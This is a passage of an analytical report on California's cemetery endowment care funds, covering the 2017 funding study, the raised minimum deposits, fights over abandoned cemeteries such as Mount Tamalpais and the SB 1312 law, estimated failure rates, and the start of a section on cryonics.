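On the Bureau's assumptions, the 180 cemeteries spent about $117.5 million on upkeep in 2016 and got $41.3 million of it from their funds. Sales and other business must have paid most of the remaining $76 million, which hid the shortfall.

Checking whether cemeteries had made the deposits required by law wouldn't have revealed the shortfall either. Every cemetery in the study reported making at least the minimum deposits over the five years, and their funds were still $1.13 billion short.

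A cemetery can narrow the gap without charging buyers more by reinvesting its fund's income while it still has plots to sell. If all 180 cemeteries had done this for ten years at 4.66%, the funds would have grown by about $690 million in 2016 dollars, again assuming that principal kept pace with inflation. At 3.44%, they would have grown by about $480 million. Either amount would have closed a good part of the gap. But the owners would have had to replace the $41 million a year they were taking from the funds, and the California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau doubted that cemeteries with weak sales could afford to.

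It also suggested investing for growth and fitting more graves into existing ground, for instance by removing roads in older cemeteries. A grave on a former road brings in a deposit and probably adds little to maintenance costs, though visitors may prefer to keep the road.

### The higher minimum deposit

The Bureau recommended that cemeteries deposit at least 10% of the price, after discounts, for every space they sell. The minimum deposit would be $250 for a grave or crypt and $150 for a niche or a scattering of ashes. These dollar amounts would be adjusted for changes in consumer prices from January 2020.

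Members of the focus group agreed that the minimum deposit had to rise and supplied their own prices, which the Bureau used to test the proposal. The Bureau calculated average deposits of $562 for a grave, $914 for a crypt and $354 for a niche. The median deposit across all kinds of space was $536, close to the $526 the funds needed.

This support is weaker than it looks. The $526 is an average, and whether the funds get enough depends on the average deposit, not the median. If cemeteries sold only graves and niches, the average deposit would fall below $526 once niches exceeded about 17% of sales, though crypt sales would raise it. And the prices came from cemeteries that chose to take part.

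The proposal helps the weakest funds least. A $250 deposit covers the $243 that a new space needs at the average yield, but leaves almost nothing for the old shortfall. A grave has to sell for $5,260 for 10% of its price to reach $526. A struggling cemetery that charges less than $2,500 would deposit $250, under a tenth of the $2,876 that the 42 worst-placed cemeteries needed on average. At their yield of 3.23%, $250 wouldn't cover the new grave's upkeep.

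The legislature acted in 2021, after Woodlawn Memorial Park, a private cemetery in Compton, had closed in serious neglect. According to documents from the state attorney general, its endowment care fund could not cover its yearly maintenance costs. The city sponsored AB 651, a bill by assembly member Mike Gipson that would originally have required the Bureau to adopt the study's recommendations through regulations. In April 2021, a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions warned that this might not give the Bureau enough authority, because the deposits were fixed in statute, and advised changing the statute itself.

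Nobody had filed opposition to the bill at that point. When the governor signed it, Jerry Desmond of the Cemetery and Mortuary Association told the Los Angeles Sentinel that his members were pleased with the higher deposits. His statement is consistent with John Llewellyn's recollection that the industry had proposed an increase before and the state had opposed it. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that higher deposits would hurt cemeteries, though most cemeteries pass the deposit on to the buyer.

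The increase came in two steps. The Assembly Committee on Business and Professions reported in 2024 that the rates suggested in the study were not fully in force before 1 January 2024, which implies that they took full effect then, more than six years after the study. Consumer prices had risen by about 28% by that date, so unless the legislature adjusted the study's $250, it was worth about $195 in 2017 dollars. Each grave sold at the old minimum in the meantime had brought in $133 less than the Bureau proposed.

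### Waiting for the second study

The Bureau had recommended repeating the study by January 2023, but AB 651 set the date at 1 January 2029. The two sets of results will therefore be 12 years apart.

Legislators have meanwhile kept using the old count. The committee's 2024 paper and a 2025 California Legislature analysis of another cemetery bill, SB 777, both report that at least 43 cemeteries have an underfunded endowment and few plots left, though the study counted 42. Those are only the worst cases. The study found that 159 of the 180 funds, including the group of 117, were too small for the spaces already sold.

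The second study should have better data. In 2016 the Bureau required cemeteries to report their acreage, but asked for the number of spaces sold only if they knew it. All 191 cemeteries with funds replied, though the Bureau worried that some might ignore a voluntary survey next time. The California Legislature's *AB-3254 Endowment care cemeteries* (2024) requires every licensed cemetery to report by 1 January 2028. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 7612.11* lists the required information, including the number of spaces sold and the number for which the cemetery has paid into its fund. With those two numbers, the Bureau could estimate how much the spaces sold without a payment into the fund will add to the cost of upkeep.

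The list doesn't include prices, planned repairs or sales forecasts. Unless the Bureau collects these separately, it will again produce a statewide indicator rather than the actuarial analysis Zinner wants for each cemetery.

It may also be too early to judge the higher deposits. If the remaining 4 million spaces take 50 years to sell, and every sale since January 2024 has brought in the full $526, the cemeteries would have collected about $90 million towards the old shortfall by January 2028, or 8% of it. A few good or bad years in the markets could easily change the funds' value by more than that, so the Bureau will need to separate new deposits from investment gains to tell whether the law is working.

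The Bureau may have trouble paying for the study, which is due in the 2028–29 fiscal year. It forecasts that it will become insolvent that year if its revenue stays flat and its costs rise by 3% a year.

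## Who takes over an abandoned cemetery: the fights of 2015 to 2026

California's 2017 study assessed whether each fund would produce enough money for upkeep, and assumed somebody would be there to spend it. Even a healthy fund can lack such a person, because the licence to run a cemetery, the fund and the land can end up held by different parties. The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau explained how this happens in its *Abandoned Cemeteries Report* of 1 June 2026. Craig and Thompson (2026) attached that report to their *Legislative Update Report* for the commission that oversees local-government boundaries in Riverside County.

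### How a cemetery ends up with nobody in charge

The process starts when the owner loses the licence. The Bureau rarely revokes one, because most owners facing discipline cancel their licence or agree to surrender it. Once the licence is gone, the Bureau can no longer enforce its maintenance standards. Ninety days later it takes title to the endowment care fund and manages it as conservator until a new licensed operator takes over. The owner keeps title to the land, and state law does not stop him from locking the gates.

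At that point nobody has a duty to mow. The owner no longer has a licence that could be revoked, the Bureau has the money but no authority over the grounds, and the city and county may step in but don't have to. The Bureau admitted that without anyone overseeing the property, maintenance stops and the funds "are not fully utilized". It can pay the fund's income to a city, a county or a licensed operator, but it has little power to pay anyone else, so relatives and volunteers who tend the graves can't count on receiving any of it.

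Conservatorship protects a fund from a dishonest owner, but it also denies access to the only person who was spending the fund on the cemetery.

California has tried twice to find someone to run abandoned cemeteries. A 2015 law, AB 180, lets a court appoint a temporary manager. The Bureau pointed out that the law doesn't make clear who should ask the court, that somebody has to pay the court costs, and that the owner can contest the appointment. The manager must also hold a licence and be willing to do the job. The judge sets the manager's pay according to what the fund can afford. Most small funds can afford nothing, so their managers work unpaid.

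AB 651, the 2021 law that also raised the minimum deposit, lets a county run a cemetery that has gone six months without a manager until the court finds one. The county can recover its costs, but only from the fund's available income. The Assembly Committee on Local Government's *SB 1312 (Richardson)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, says it is unclear whether any county has done this.

The county can also auction the land once the owner has failed to pay property tax for five years. The Bureau thought it unlikely that anyone would buy. A typical abandoned cemetery has a small fund and few plots left to sell. Its buyer would have to honour burials that earlier customers had already paid for, and would face years of postponed repairs and possible lawsuits.

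### Lincoln Memorial Park

Lincoln Memorial Park, founded in 1934 in what is now Carson, Los Angeles County, closed without warning the state. In August 2023 members of the public told the Bureau that its gates were shut. The Bureau confirmed on 8 August that the owner and manager had stopped maintaining the grounds. When the Bureau contacted them, they asked to cancel their licences.

Laura Richardson, the state senator for the area, attributes the abandonment to health problems. If she is right, the cemetery failed because the few people it depended on became unable to run it and no one was obliged to replace them. That could have happened without theft or a market crash.

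The Bureau took over the fund, approved a burial and looked for a temporary manager. Neither Carson nor Los Angeles County could provide continuing care. Three years later, in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development* (2026), Richardson told fellow senators that people had torn out grave markers and opened mausoleums to steal jewellery at cemeteries in her area. She said volunteers had no money for security, so they left guard dogs in the grounds overnight, and someone killed the dogs.

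### Mount Tamalpais and the $50 million

In 2022, the Bureau began taking action against the owner of Mount Tamalpais Cemetery, which is about 150 years old and lies in San Rafael, north of San Francisco, for neglecting the grounds and mishandling the fund. Millions of dollars had gone into unsuitable investments and personal expenses. In Marin County's *June 11 Opposition to SB 777 (Richardson)* (2025), the president of the county board of supervisors lists real estate, classic cars and speculative assets among the purchases. She also complains that the Bureau had known for years that the owner wasn't filing annual accounts, and that millions more disappeared before the Bureau acted.

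In 2025 the Bureau revoked the licence and ordered the owner to stop operating. A court put it in charge of the funds of four cemeteries that year:

- Mount Tamalpais Cemetery, San Rafael
- Chapel of the Light, Fresno
- Evergreen Cemetery, Oakland
- Skyview Memorial Lawn, Vallejo

These appear to be the four cemeteries that the Assembly Committee on Local Government says the same owner controlled. According to the committee, their funds held more than $50 million when the Bureau seized them. Even after the losses, that was about $12.5 million each, nearly twice the average for California's funds in 2016.

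The money did little for Mount Tamalpais. According to Marin County's factsheet for legislators, *Restoring Mt. Tamalpais Cemetery* (2026), the site was overgrown and received no maintenance, though the Bureau had controlled its fund since the previous year. Fire crews had cleared some vegetation because it threatened nearby houses. The county asked the state for $2 million in the 2026–27 budget to restore basic care and cited earlier state spending on Lincoln as a precedent.

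If the four funds earned 4%, they would produce $2 million a year, as much as Marin was asking taxpayers to provide for one of the cemeteries. Mount Tamalpais has a claim only on its own fund, whose share of the $50 million isn't given in these documents, and some of the money may be in assets that pay little income or are hard to sell. But at 4%, an average fund among the four would still earn $500,000 a year. The main obstacle at Mount Tamalpais seems to have been that nobody was both entitled and willing to spend the money, rather than a shortage of it.

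The cemetery had no licensed operator but went on burying people in the hundreds of plots that families had already bought. It couldn't sell new ones. After a car crash killed four local teenagers, one Jewish family wanted to bury their daughter there quickly, as their religion requires, and learned that the Bureau's order prevented the sale. They were able to bury her there only because they found a private owner who would sell them a plot. Marin asked the state not to revoke a licence in future without a plan for what happens next. That request is reasonable, but waiting for a plan also leaves a thief in control for longer.

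### Why the counties refused

In 2025 Richardson introduced SB 777, which would have made local governments take over abandoned endowment care cemeteries. A later version added grants, which the Bureau would have funded by raising every fee it charges. Counties still objected, and Marin County (2025) said in a second letter that the grants did not address the causes of abandonment or the long-term costs.

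The counties' best argument was that they would have to cover a shortfall every year. At the average figures from the 2017 study, a cemetery that has sold 10,000 spaces costs $113,400 a year to maintain, and its fund provides $49,800. Whoever takes over has to find the remaining $63,500 or so each year, plus the cost of repairing whatever the last owner neglected. An abandoned cemetery is usually worse off than average, since a well-funded one with plots to sell is more likely to attract a buyer.

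The counties also objected to improving someone else's property. If a county clears a private cemetery's paths and repairs its water pipes, the cemetery's value may rise, and the owner can then sell it without repaying the county. An owner who expects this has a reason to put off maintenance.

This is a flaw in the existing law, which lets a county look after a cemetery it doesn't own. It is a weaker objection to a takeover, because once the county holds the title, there is no private owner to enrich. The Bureau also described most small abandoned cemeteries as worthless to investors. Both claims can be true of different cemeteries, but an owner is unlikely to profit much when a county repairs a full cemetery that nobody wants to buy.

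Marin also complained in the letter that SB 777 would do nothing to prevent the next failure, and asked for earlier enforcement, deposits that rise with inflation (which the 2021 law had not provided for), and a rule limiting funds to safe assets such as Treasury bonds, highly rated municipal bonds and diversified, investment-grade mutual funds. That rule would have ruled out the classic cars. A strict version would protect funds from bad owners, but it would also push them back into bonds, which would weaken the funds that good owners run.

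Richardson's case for a takeover started with the owners' incentives. A cemetery stops being profitable when it fills up, and private owners often walk away. Families can't easily move their dead to a better-run cemetery, and the law made them pay for care in advance. If the county won't take over, relatives are left to do the work unpaid, and there are graves they can't find or reach. Marin received more than 200 letters from residents and families in the spring of 2026.

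At a public meeting the Bureau held in December 2025, people asked whether a cemetery without a licence would still honour funerals and burials they had paid for, and who would be liable if a visitor got hurt. One person wanted the Bureau to have the power to remove a manager and install a temporary one.

Richardson told the Senate committee that 187 private cemeteries in California were "subject to abandonment". The Bureau licenses about 190, so she was evidently counting cemeteries that could in principle be abandoned rather than those in trouble.

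The counties won at first. According to the California Legislature's analysis, legislators deleted the takeover from SB 777 and instead required a working group that was already due to study the problem to report by June 2026 rather than January 2028.

### What the Bureau recommended

The working group met once in person, on 21 January 2026. It included people from the cemetery industry, the counties and cities, the public cemetery districts and the legislature's staff. They agreed that the state needed a legal definition of abandonment before it could do anything else, since no official is responsible for declaring that a licensed cemetery has stopped operating.

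The group suggested requiring in every case that the cemetery had been unlicensed for a set period and that the Bureau had taken over its fund. There should also be clear evidence of neglect, such as tax liens, official citations or visitors being unable to get in. After giving the owner notice and a chance to appeal, a local government would declare the cemetery abandoned. It would then take the title through a process the group wanted to be "quick and easy", unlike compulsory purchase or a tax sale.

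The local government would keep the cemetery only if nobody else wanted it. It would first look for a licensed operator or a nonprofit to take over, offering some protection from the old owner's debts and several years to bring the grounds up to standard. In its report, the Bureau also asked for authority to pay fund income to nonprofits, which would let at least some of the people already caring for these graves get paid.

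The group listed options for long-term funding but did not choose one. The state could contribute, the new owner could sell more plots, or one body could look after several cemeteries and invest their funds together. The Bureau warned that pooled funds would be impossible to separate if one of the cemeteries later changed owners.

The cheapest option was to declare the cemetery a pioneer memorial (a historic burial ground) and limit care to what the fund's income could pay for. Mucklow had proposed promising much the same in 1935. At a cemetery with the average fund, that income would pay for a little under half of the upkeep the Bureau thought necessary.

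To discourage abandonment, the report also suggested that owners who left a cemetery could lose the land, remain liable for unpaid property tax and perhaps lose any other licences from the Bureau. Losing other licences would probably be the strongest deterrent, at least for companies that own several cemeteries or funeral homes. Losing a full cemetery would deter few owners, since the land costs money to maintain and brings in no more sales.

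### SB 1312, as drafted and as passed

Richardson put many of these recommendations into a new bill, SB 1312, in June 2026. Legislators changed it considerably before the governor signed it, and it became law on 27 September as Chapter 696 of the year's statutes. The table compares the June draft, as analysed by the Assembly Committee on Local Government, with the digest of the final law in CalMatters' *SB 1312* (2026).

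| | Draft of 18 June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares abandonment | A city or county, by resolution | The county |
| Conditions | No licence for at least a year, fund in conservatorship, and at least one sign of neglect or abandonment | Formerly licensed, fund in conservatorship, and harm to public health, safety or welfare, among other criteria |
| Notice to the owner | 90 days | 90 days, in which to correct the problems |
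| Title to the land | Passes to the city or county a year after the declaration | May pass to the county after the declaration |
| The fund | Available to whoever looks after the cemetery | Passes to the county within three years of the title, for care of that cemetery only |
| Who can run it for the public owner | Religious bodies, public cemeteries, some private burial parks, licensed operators | A California nonprofit corporation |

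The draft also had a second route through the courts. If a judge found that a cemetery's licence had lapsed or that its owner had abandoned it, the court would have had to authorise burials that people had already paid for, arrange care and seek a new owner. Under either route, the new owner would not have inherited the previous owner's debts, taxes or fines. While making the site safe, a city or county would also have had three years' protection from claims over what the previous owner had done.

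The draft treated an owner's voluntary departure as sufficient evidence of neglect. Once the licence had been gone for a year and the Bureau held the fund, the owner could therefore have met the remaining condition by leaving. That is sensible for the families, who shouldn't have to wait for the graves to deteriorate, but it makes it fairly easy for an owner who is tired of running a cemetery to give it up.

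Public cemetery districts worried that they would have to pay. California has 256 of them, and they run cemeteries as local public services. The California Special Districts Association told the committee that under a 1996 ballot measure, a district needs two-thirds approval from voters or property owners to raise new money from taxes and property charges. A district that inherited a neglected cemetery might have to cut services at the one it already ran. The committee proposed barring counties from transferring a cemetery to a district unless the district's trustees first voted to accept it.

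In July CALAFCO, the association of boundary commissions, said in *SB 1312 (Richardson, 2026) Cemetery and Funeral Bureau* (2026) that it opposed the bill unless legislators changed its provisions on forming or enlarging a cemetery district, which is normally the commissions' job.

Marin County, which had fought SB 777, supported the new bill. Its *June 19 Support for SB 1312 (Richardson)* (2026) praised the bill for using "may" rather than "shall", so that each county could decide for itself. The final law requires more of counties. If a county determines that a cemetery has been abandoned, it must notify the owner, and if the owner does nothing for 90 days, the county must make the declaration.

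But the obligation depends on the county making that determination. A county that doesn't want the cemetery can presumably avoid making it, and even after a declaration the title only "may" pass to the county. The law is therefore likely to help most where a county already wants to act but was afraid of the liabilities, and it offers less to families in a county that would prefer not to make the determination.

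At the hearing on 26 August, a senator asked what would happen if the county refused. Richardson answered that she hoped access to the fund would persuade it. If it didn't, she suggested, the local boundary commission could assign the cemetery to a public district, or a new district could take it. She said she would bring a third bill the following year. For now, California has a procedure for a public takeover but doesn't require any public body to carry one out.

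The delay in transferring the fund may also matter, because the county could hold the land for up to three years while the Bureau still has the money. Older law lets the county recover some costs from the fund's income during that time, but the county has to pay the bills first and then ask for the money.

Prevention got little attention. The committee noted that the June draft left out most of the working group's ideas for stopping abandonment. One provision, which would have let cemeteries report on their funds every three or five years instead of annually, seemed to go in the wrong direction. The Bureau's report had discussed this change only for new owners of abandoned cemeteries. The final law requires an audit for each year of the reporting period, which suggests that the longer interval survived in some form. If so, warnings like the missing accounts at Mount Tamalpais will come later.

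Marin also needed its own law. Assembly member Damon Connolly told the same hearing that the county couldn't own or manage Mount Tamalpais in the long term, and that its officials had realised late in the session that SB 1312 didn't fit their situation. His bill, AB 929, lets Marin transfer ownership and management of the cemetery to a nonprofit or a licensed operator, and temporarily protects the new owner from liabilities the old one created. *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 9.27.2026* (Governor of California, 2026) lists it among the bills he signed. The law applies only to this cemetery and expires on 1 January 2029, which gives Marin about two years to find a new owner.

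Neither law has had time to work. According to RCRC's *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026), an update from an association of rural counties, bills from that session take effect on 1 January 2027 unless they are urgent or name another date.

### Other ways to find an owner

New York has put the duty on its towns for much longer, but it requires little of them. Under its Town Law, a town board must have the grass and weeds removed at least three times a year from burial grounds that no trustees or other body control. A town can't avoid this by not declaring the cemetery abandoned.

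A Maryland law that the governor approved in May 2026 lets a public body acquire an abandoned cemetery in order to pass it to a community of descendants, a veterans' group or a nonprofit, according to LegiScan's *MD SB233* (2026). It also lets certain people go to court when an owner proposes to sell a cemetery or put the land to another use. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 233* shows that legislators also wanted most cemetery sales to need approval from the state's director of cemetery oversight. Michigan had a similar rule when it approved Smart, so the value of Maryland's will depend on how carefully the director vets buyers.

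The Maryland approach suits a cemetery that some group cares about. Descendants of the people buried in a historic graveyard may well want to own it, and may raise money that a county would not vote to spend. A large commercial cemetery from the 1950s, with a worn-out irrigation system and graves belonging to thousands of unrelated families, seems much less likely to find such a group.

Virginia requires even less of the public. LegiScan's *VA HB1237* (2026) describes a law passed in April 2026 that lets a neighbouring landowner or an incorporated nonprofit ask a court for an exclusive licence to maintain an abandoned graveyard. The owner must be unknown or impossible to find, and the applicant must show a good-faith effort to look. The licence removes the risk of trespassing for volunteers, but the law wouldn't have helped at Mount Tamalpais, where the owner was known.

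In West Virginia, *Senate Bill 1066* (Woodrum, 2026) proposed rules on continuity of responsibility for a cemetery's care and on owners who evade their obligations, which the attorney general could enforce. The idea is attractive because it puts the cost back on those who profited from the sales. But it works only against an owner who still has money, and a company that has sold its last plot and distributed its profits has little left to recover.

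### What care the public provides

A county that steps in temporarily under California's 2021 law must keep the grounds open to visitors, cut the grass, prune the trees and shrubs, clear litter from public areas, and water the plants enough to keep them as green as the available supply allows. These duties don't include repairing roads, straightening headstones or guarding the mausoleums.

New York's minimum is lower still, at three mowings a year. Kinzer, the Florida cemetery manager, estimated 39 mowings a year at $45 an acre. At that price, mowing ten acres would cost $17,550 a year on his schedule and $1,350 on New York's. Florida has a longer growing season, so a New York cemetery would need fewer mowings to stay as tidy, but three are only enough to keep the graves visible.

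Burials that people have already paid for get more protection than perpetual care. The June draft of SB 1312 would have required a city or county to record and honour these burials. The final law lets a nonprofit oversee them without becoming a licensed cemetery, provided it sells no new plots. A person whose grandparents paid for perpetual care can expect a Californian county that takes over the cemetery to keep the gate open and the grass cut, but cannot force a county to take over.

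## How often the promise fails, and which funds have held

Many states told GAO they kept no count of their cemeteries, but California publishes enough to estimate a rough failure rate. Lincoln Memorial Park has lost its operator, as have the four cemeteries whose funds the state's regulator took over in 2025. That makes five, in a state that licenses about 190.

Perpetual care can fail when the fund's income is too small to cover the upkeep, when someone steals or misuses the money, or when the cemetery loses its operator.

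| Failure | Known cases in California | Out of | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below cost | 159 cemeteries | 180 cemeteries with funds | 2016 | 88%, at one date |
| Money stolen or misused | 1 to 4 cemeteries, all under one owner | About 190 cemeteries, holding about $2.3 billion | July 2018 to June 2026 | 0.07% to 0.26% a year |
| Operator gone | 5 cemeteries | About 190 cemeteries | July 2018 to June 2026 | 0.33% a year |

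The two yearly rates divide the known cases by 1,535 cemetery-years, meaning one licensed cemetery for one year.

### Shortfalls are common and citations are rare

The 88% figure from the 2017 study doesn't mean that 159 cemeteries were overgrown. The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau inspects every licensed cemetery once a year without warning. In the five years to June 2023, it issued an average of eight citations a year that included a breach of its maintenance standards, so it cited at most about 4% of cemeteries over maintenance in a typical year. Only three cemeteries faced formal discipline over maintenance in those five years.

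Citations miss some neglect. At Pierce Brothers Valhalla, a cemetery of more than 100 acres, burrowing rodents kept covering the markers with soil. The Bureau sent a warning letter, reopened the case when the complainant objected, and closed it again after deciding that the cemetery was taking the necessary steps. But lenient inspectors can hardly explain the whole gap between 88% and 4%. Most of these cemeteries still have plot sales to pay for mowing.

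The shortfall may also have narrowed. The funds held $1.2 billion at the end of 2016 and about $2.3 billion as of the Bureau's 2024 report. If both figures cover the same funds and the payout rate hasn't changed, the funds would now earn about $79 million a year. That is about two-thirds of the study's upkeep estimate, adjusted for inflation, up from 44% in 2016. This comparison leaves out the cost of maintaining graves sold since then.

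### Thefts are too few to average

California's one large recent case involved the owner of Mount Tamalpais, who controlled four cemeteries. The Assembly Committee on Local Government describes money diverted from a single trust, so anywhere from one to four cemeteries may have lost money. Even if the owner misspent $20 million, that would be less than 1% of the money in the state's care funds.

Michigan's figure is much higher. Clayton Smart's theft took about 31% of the state's cemetery trust money, or roughly 1.4% a year when spread over the 22 years since. But choosing Michigan because of Smart's theft guarantees a high figure. California's would also be higher if the count started in 1995, the year of its earlier scandals. Because thefts this large are rare, any average depends mostly on which state and years it covers.

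### Counting lost operators

California doesn't seem to publish a yearly list of cemeteries that have lost their operators, and its disciplinary statistics are little help in counting them. The Assembly Committee on Business and Professions reports 35 revocations and eight surrenders over five years, but these cover every kind of licence the Bureau issues, including embalmers' and salespeople's. They also leave out owners who cancel their own licences.

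The fifth column is a rough reconstruction from the licence counts, calculated as the total at the start of the year plus new licences minus the total at the end.

| Year to 30 June | Active cemetery licences | Expired but renewable | New licences issued | Licences that ended | Cemeteries known to have lost their operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 193 | 2 | 2 | – | 0 |
| 2020 | 193 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
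| 2021 | 194 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 2022 | 193 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 192 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | 1 (Lincoln) |
| 2025 and 2026 | About 190 | – | – | – | 4 |

From mid-2019 to mid-2023, 24 licences ended and the Bureau issued 23, so the total fell by only one. The Bureau attributes its rise in applications to people buying existing businesses, so in most cases a seller's licence probably ended and the buyer's began. The missing cemetery could be Woodlawn in Compton, which had closed by 2021. Including it would raise the yearly rate from 0.33% to 0.39%.

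There were 192 active licences in mid-2023, and Senator Richardson put the number of private cemeteries at 187 in 2026. Lincoln and the four cemeteries of 2025 probably account for the drop of five, though the match could be a coincidence.

The same figures give a rough idea of how often cemeteries are sold. If nearly all the 25 licences issued in five years went to buyers, about 2.6% of cemeteries were sold each year. At that rate, a cemetery would be sold two or three times in a century, and each sale is another opportunity for a buyer like Smart or Nelms to take money from its fund.

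### From a yearly rate to a century

Suppose a cemetery has a chance *h* of losing its operator in any given year. It gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, through two years with probability (1 − *h*)², and through *t* years with probability

S = (1 − *h*)ᵗ

Small yearly risks add up to large ones over such long periods.

| Yearly chance of losing the operator | Where the figure comes from | Still operating after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
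|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | Low end of the range for California | 96% | 67% |
| 0.33% | California, July 2018 to June 2026 | 72% | 4% |
| 0.5% | Illustration | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.9% | California, July 2023 to June 2026 only | 40% | 0.01% |
| 1% | Illustration | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1.2% | High end of the range for California | 30% | 0.0006% |

The range is wide because one owner accounts for four of the five losses, so California had only two separate events in eight years. If such events happen at random, the standard 95% range for their long-run frequency is one every 33 years to nine per decade. At an average of two and a half cemeteries per event, the loss rate is 0.04% to 1.2% a year.

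S is the chance of an unbroken run, but a break isn't always permanent. The committee thought another manager might still take on the four cemeteries of 2025. A county or nonprofit can also reopen a cemetery after years of neglect, cut the grass and reset the headstones.

The formula also assumes that the risk never changes, which is probably wrong. The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau expects owners to close their businesses as they run out of spaces to sell, and the number of abandoned or unlicensed cemeteries to rise over the next five to ten years. Some owners have already handed their funds to the Bureau to avoid the cost of yearly audits, while cutting staff and visiting hours. These owners are not counted as lost operators until they no longer have a licence.

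Suppose a cemetery's risk of failing is 0.1% a year for the 80 years it spends selling plots and 2% a year afterwards. Its chance of lasting a century is 62%, almost the same as with a constant risk of 0.5%. Its chance of lasting two centuries is 8%, compared with 37% at the constant rate. A century of records from cemeteries that were mostly still selling could therefore fit both patterns and give little warning of failures in the second century.

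The five Californian losses don't yet show this effect clearly. Lincoln's owner apparently left because of ill health, and the owner of the other four had more than $50 million in the funds. The test will be what happens to the 42 cemeteries that had weak funds and few plots left in the 2017 study. If one of them lost its operator every year, those losses alone would bring the statewide rate to about 0.5%.

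Assuming a constant failure rate can also make survival estimates too pessimistic. Suppose half of all cemeteries have sound managers and a 0.1% yearly risk of failure, and the other half have a 1% risk. If every cemetery instead had the average risk of 0.55%, only 0.4% would still be operating after 1,000 years. In the mixed group 18% would be, nearly all of them from the well-managed half. A minority of institutions can therefore be very durable even when the average survival rate is low, but this is useful only if someone can identify them in advance.

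### Mount Pleasant and the unnamed 21

The Mount Pleasant Group of Cemeteries in Toronto is a good candidate. The legislature set it up in 1855 as a nonprofit public trust, and it runs ten cemeteries along with funeral centres, crematoria and mausoleums. By 2023 it held about 1,400 acres and a perpetual-care fund of C$581 million, or about US$430 million. That averages US$43 million per cemetery, more than six times the 2016 average in California.

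At 4%, the fund would produce about C$23 million a year, or C$16,600 an acre. If upkeep costs as much per space as in California, adjusted for inflation, and each acre holds 1,500 spaces, that would maintain about 800 fully sold acres, a little over half of the Group's land. Toronto's lawns need less watering than California's, and some of the land must still be unsold, so the fund could cover a much larger share of the upkeep. A definite answer would require the Group's own yearly maintenance costs, and critics have complained that it discloses too little.

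Its governance has been less secure than its finances, which survived a long dispute over who was entitled to oversee them. In 2013 a residents' group, Friends of Toronto Public Cemeteries, went to court to have the Group recognised as a public trust with elected trustees and government supervision. A judge ruled in 2018 that a trust dating from 1826 was still in force, ordered a public meeting to confirm or replace the seven directors, and found that the Group had exceeded its powers by running funeral homes. The Court of Appeal for Ontario overturned much of that ruling in 2020, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal.

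The trust of 1855 has lasted 171 years, but it did not keep its first graves where they were. It began by closing Toronto's Potter's Field, a burial ground about 30 years old, because residents of the growing village around it wanted it gone. The trustees moved most of the dead to another cemetery and the rest to Mount Pleasant after it opened in 1876. Lasting 171 years is not extraordinary either, since at California's failure rate of 0.33% a year, about 57% of cemeteries would last that long.

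American successes are harder to name. The California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau didn't name the 21 cemeteries whose funds it judged sufficient in 2017. Mount Auburn, near Boston, opened in 1831, was publishing accounts of its Repair Fund by 1896, and still buries people. This is good evidence that the operator is durable, but it doesn't show that the money paid for a lot in the 19th century covers that lot's care today.

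### What the survivors have in common

Mount Pleasant is large, and size seems to help. Most of the 42 California cemeteries in the worst financial position are small, and a yearly audit takes a bigger share of a small fund's income. But size also gives one person access to more money, as it did for the owners of 28 cemeteries in Michigan and four in California.

Mount Pleasant has also always had new ground to sell as its older ground filled up, because it opened or acquired cemeteries throughout the 20th century, most recently in 1993. Those sales are probably a large part of its success, and they mean that the Group as a whole has never had to rely on its perpetual-care fund alone.

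A public trust is also safer because it has no shares that someone like Smart could buy. But nonprofit status alone doesn't guarantee good care, as Bayside Cemetery in Queens shows.

Depositing more than the law requires does not reliably keep a cemetery's fund from falling short. In 2016, about 60% of California's cemeteries with funds, or roughly 108 of 180, deposited more than the minimum. Only 21 cemeteries were well funded, so at least 87 or so of those 108 were short.

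None of these comparisons can show what causes a fund to last, because nobody has followed similar cemeteries with and without each feature.

### Cemeteries missing from the count

A collection of known cases will overstate how often funds fail, because newspapers and prosecutors write about theft and overgrown graves and have no reason to write about a cemetery whose fund has paid for its upkeep for decades. The Californian figures avoid most of this problem because they cover every licensed cemetery.

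But it leaves out the exempt cemeteries, which outnumber the licensed ones. These include cemeteries run by the military and tribal organisations, according to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development. According to Craig and Thompson's copy of the 2026 working group's report, one member wanted to discuss every cemetery in the state, but the group kept to the private ones that the Bureau regulates.

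The missing cemeteries could push the failure rate either way. A public district can draw on taxes, so it may be safer than a private company. A small 19th-century burial ground with no fund may have lost its last caretaker before anyone kept a register. Similarly, the 68 licensed cemeteries that opened before 1900 are only those that survived until the Bureau's 2017 count.

The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau could improve the estimate with information it already has. According to minutes it published (Cemetery and Funeral Bureau, 2025), a committee member asked whether the Bureau could detect cemeteries heading for abandonment. Its chief replied that it could identify those that were underfunded and nearly out of plots, and that it brought them to the legislature's attention. Counting each year how many of those cemeteries then lost their operators would measure the risk of abandonment after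 the plots run out.

Better records can't make the history of these funds any longer. Eight years of data from 190 cemeteries add up to 1,535 cemetery-years, but all of those cemeteries had the same regulator and went through the same markets. Most of the funds are also young. No fund that California's 1955 law made compulsory will be 100 years old before 2055.

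## Promises of indefinite upkeep for frozen bodies and AI models

Cryonics organisations freeze people who have just died, in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and promise to keep them frozen until then. Like a buyer of perpetual cemetery care, the customer pays for endless upkeep and won't be around to check on it. The bodies are kept in liquid nitrogen, which slowly boils away. If nobody tops it up, they thaw and the damage is permanent, whereas a cemetery can recover from ten years of neglect.

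### The bodies at Chatsworth

In January 1967 Bob Nelson, president of the Cryonics Society of California, helped freeze the first man, a retired psychology professor named James Bedford. A newspaper profile quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Cryonics History, Lest We Forget* (2014) describes the television appearances and magazine covers that followed, and the scandal 12 years later over nine other bodies that had thawed while Nelson was keeping them in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, Los Angeles.

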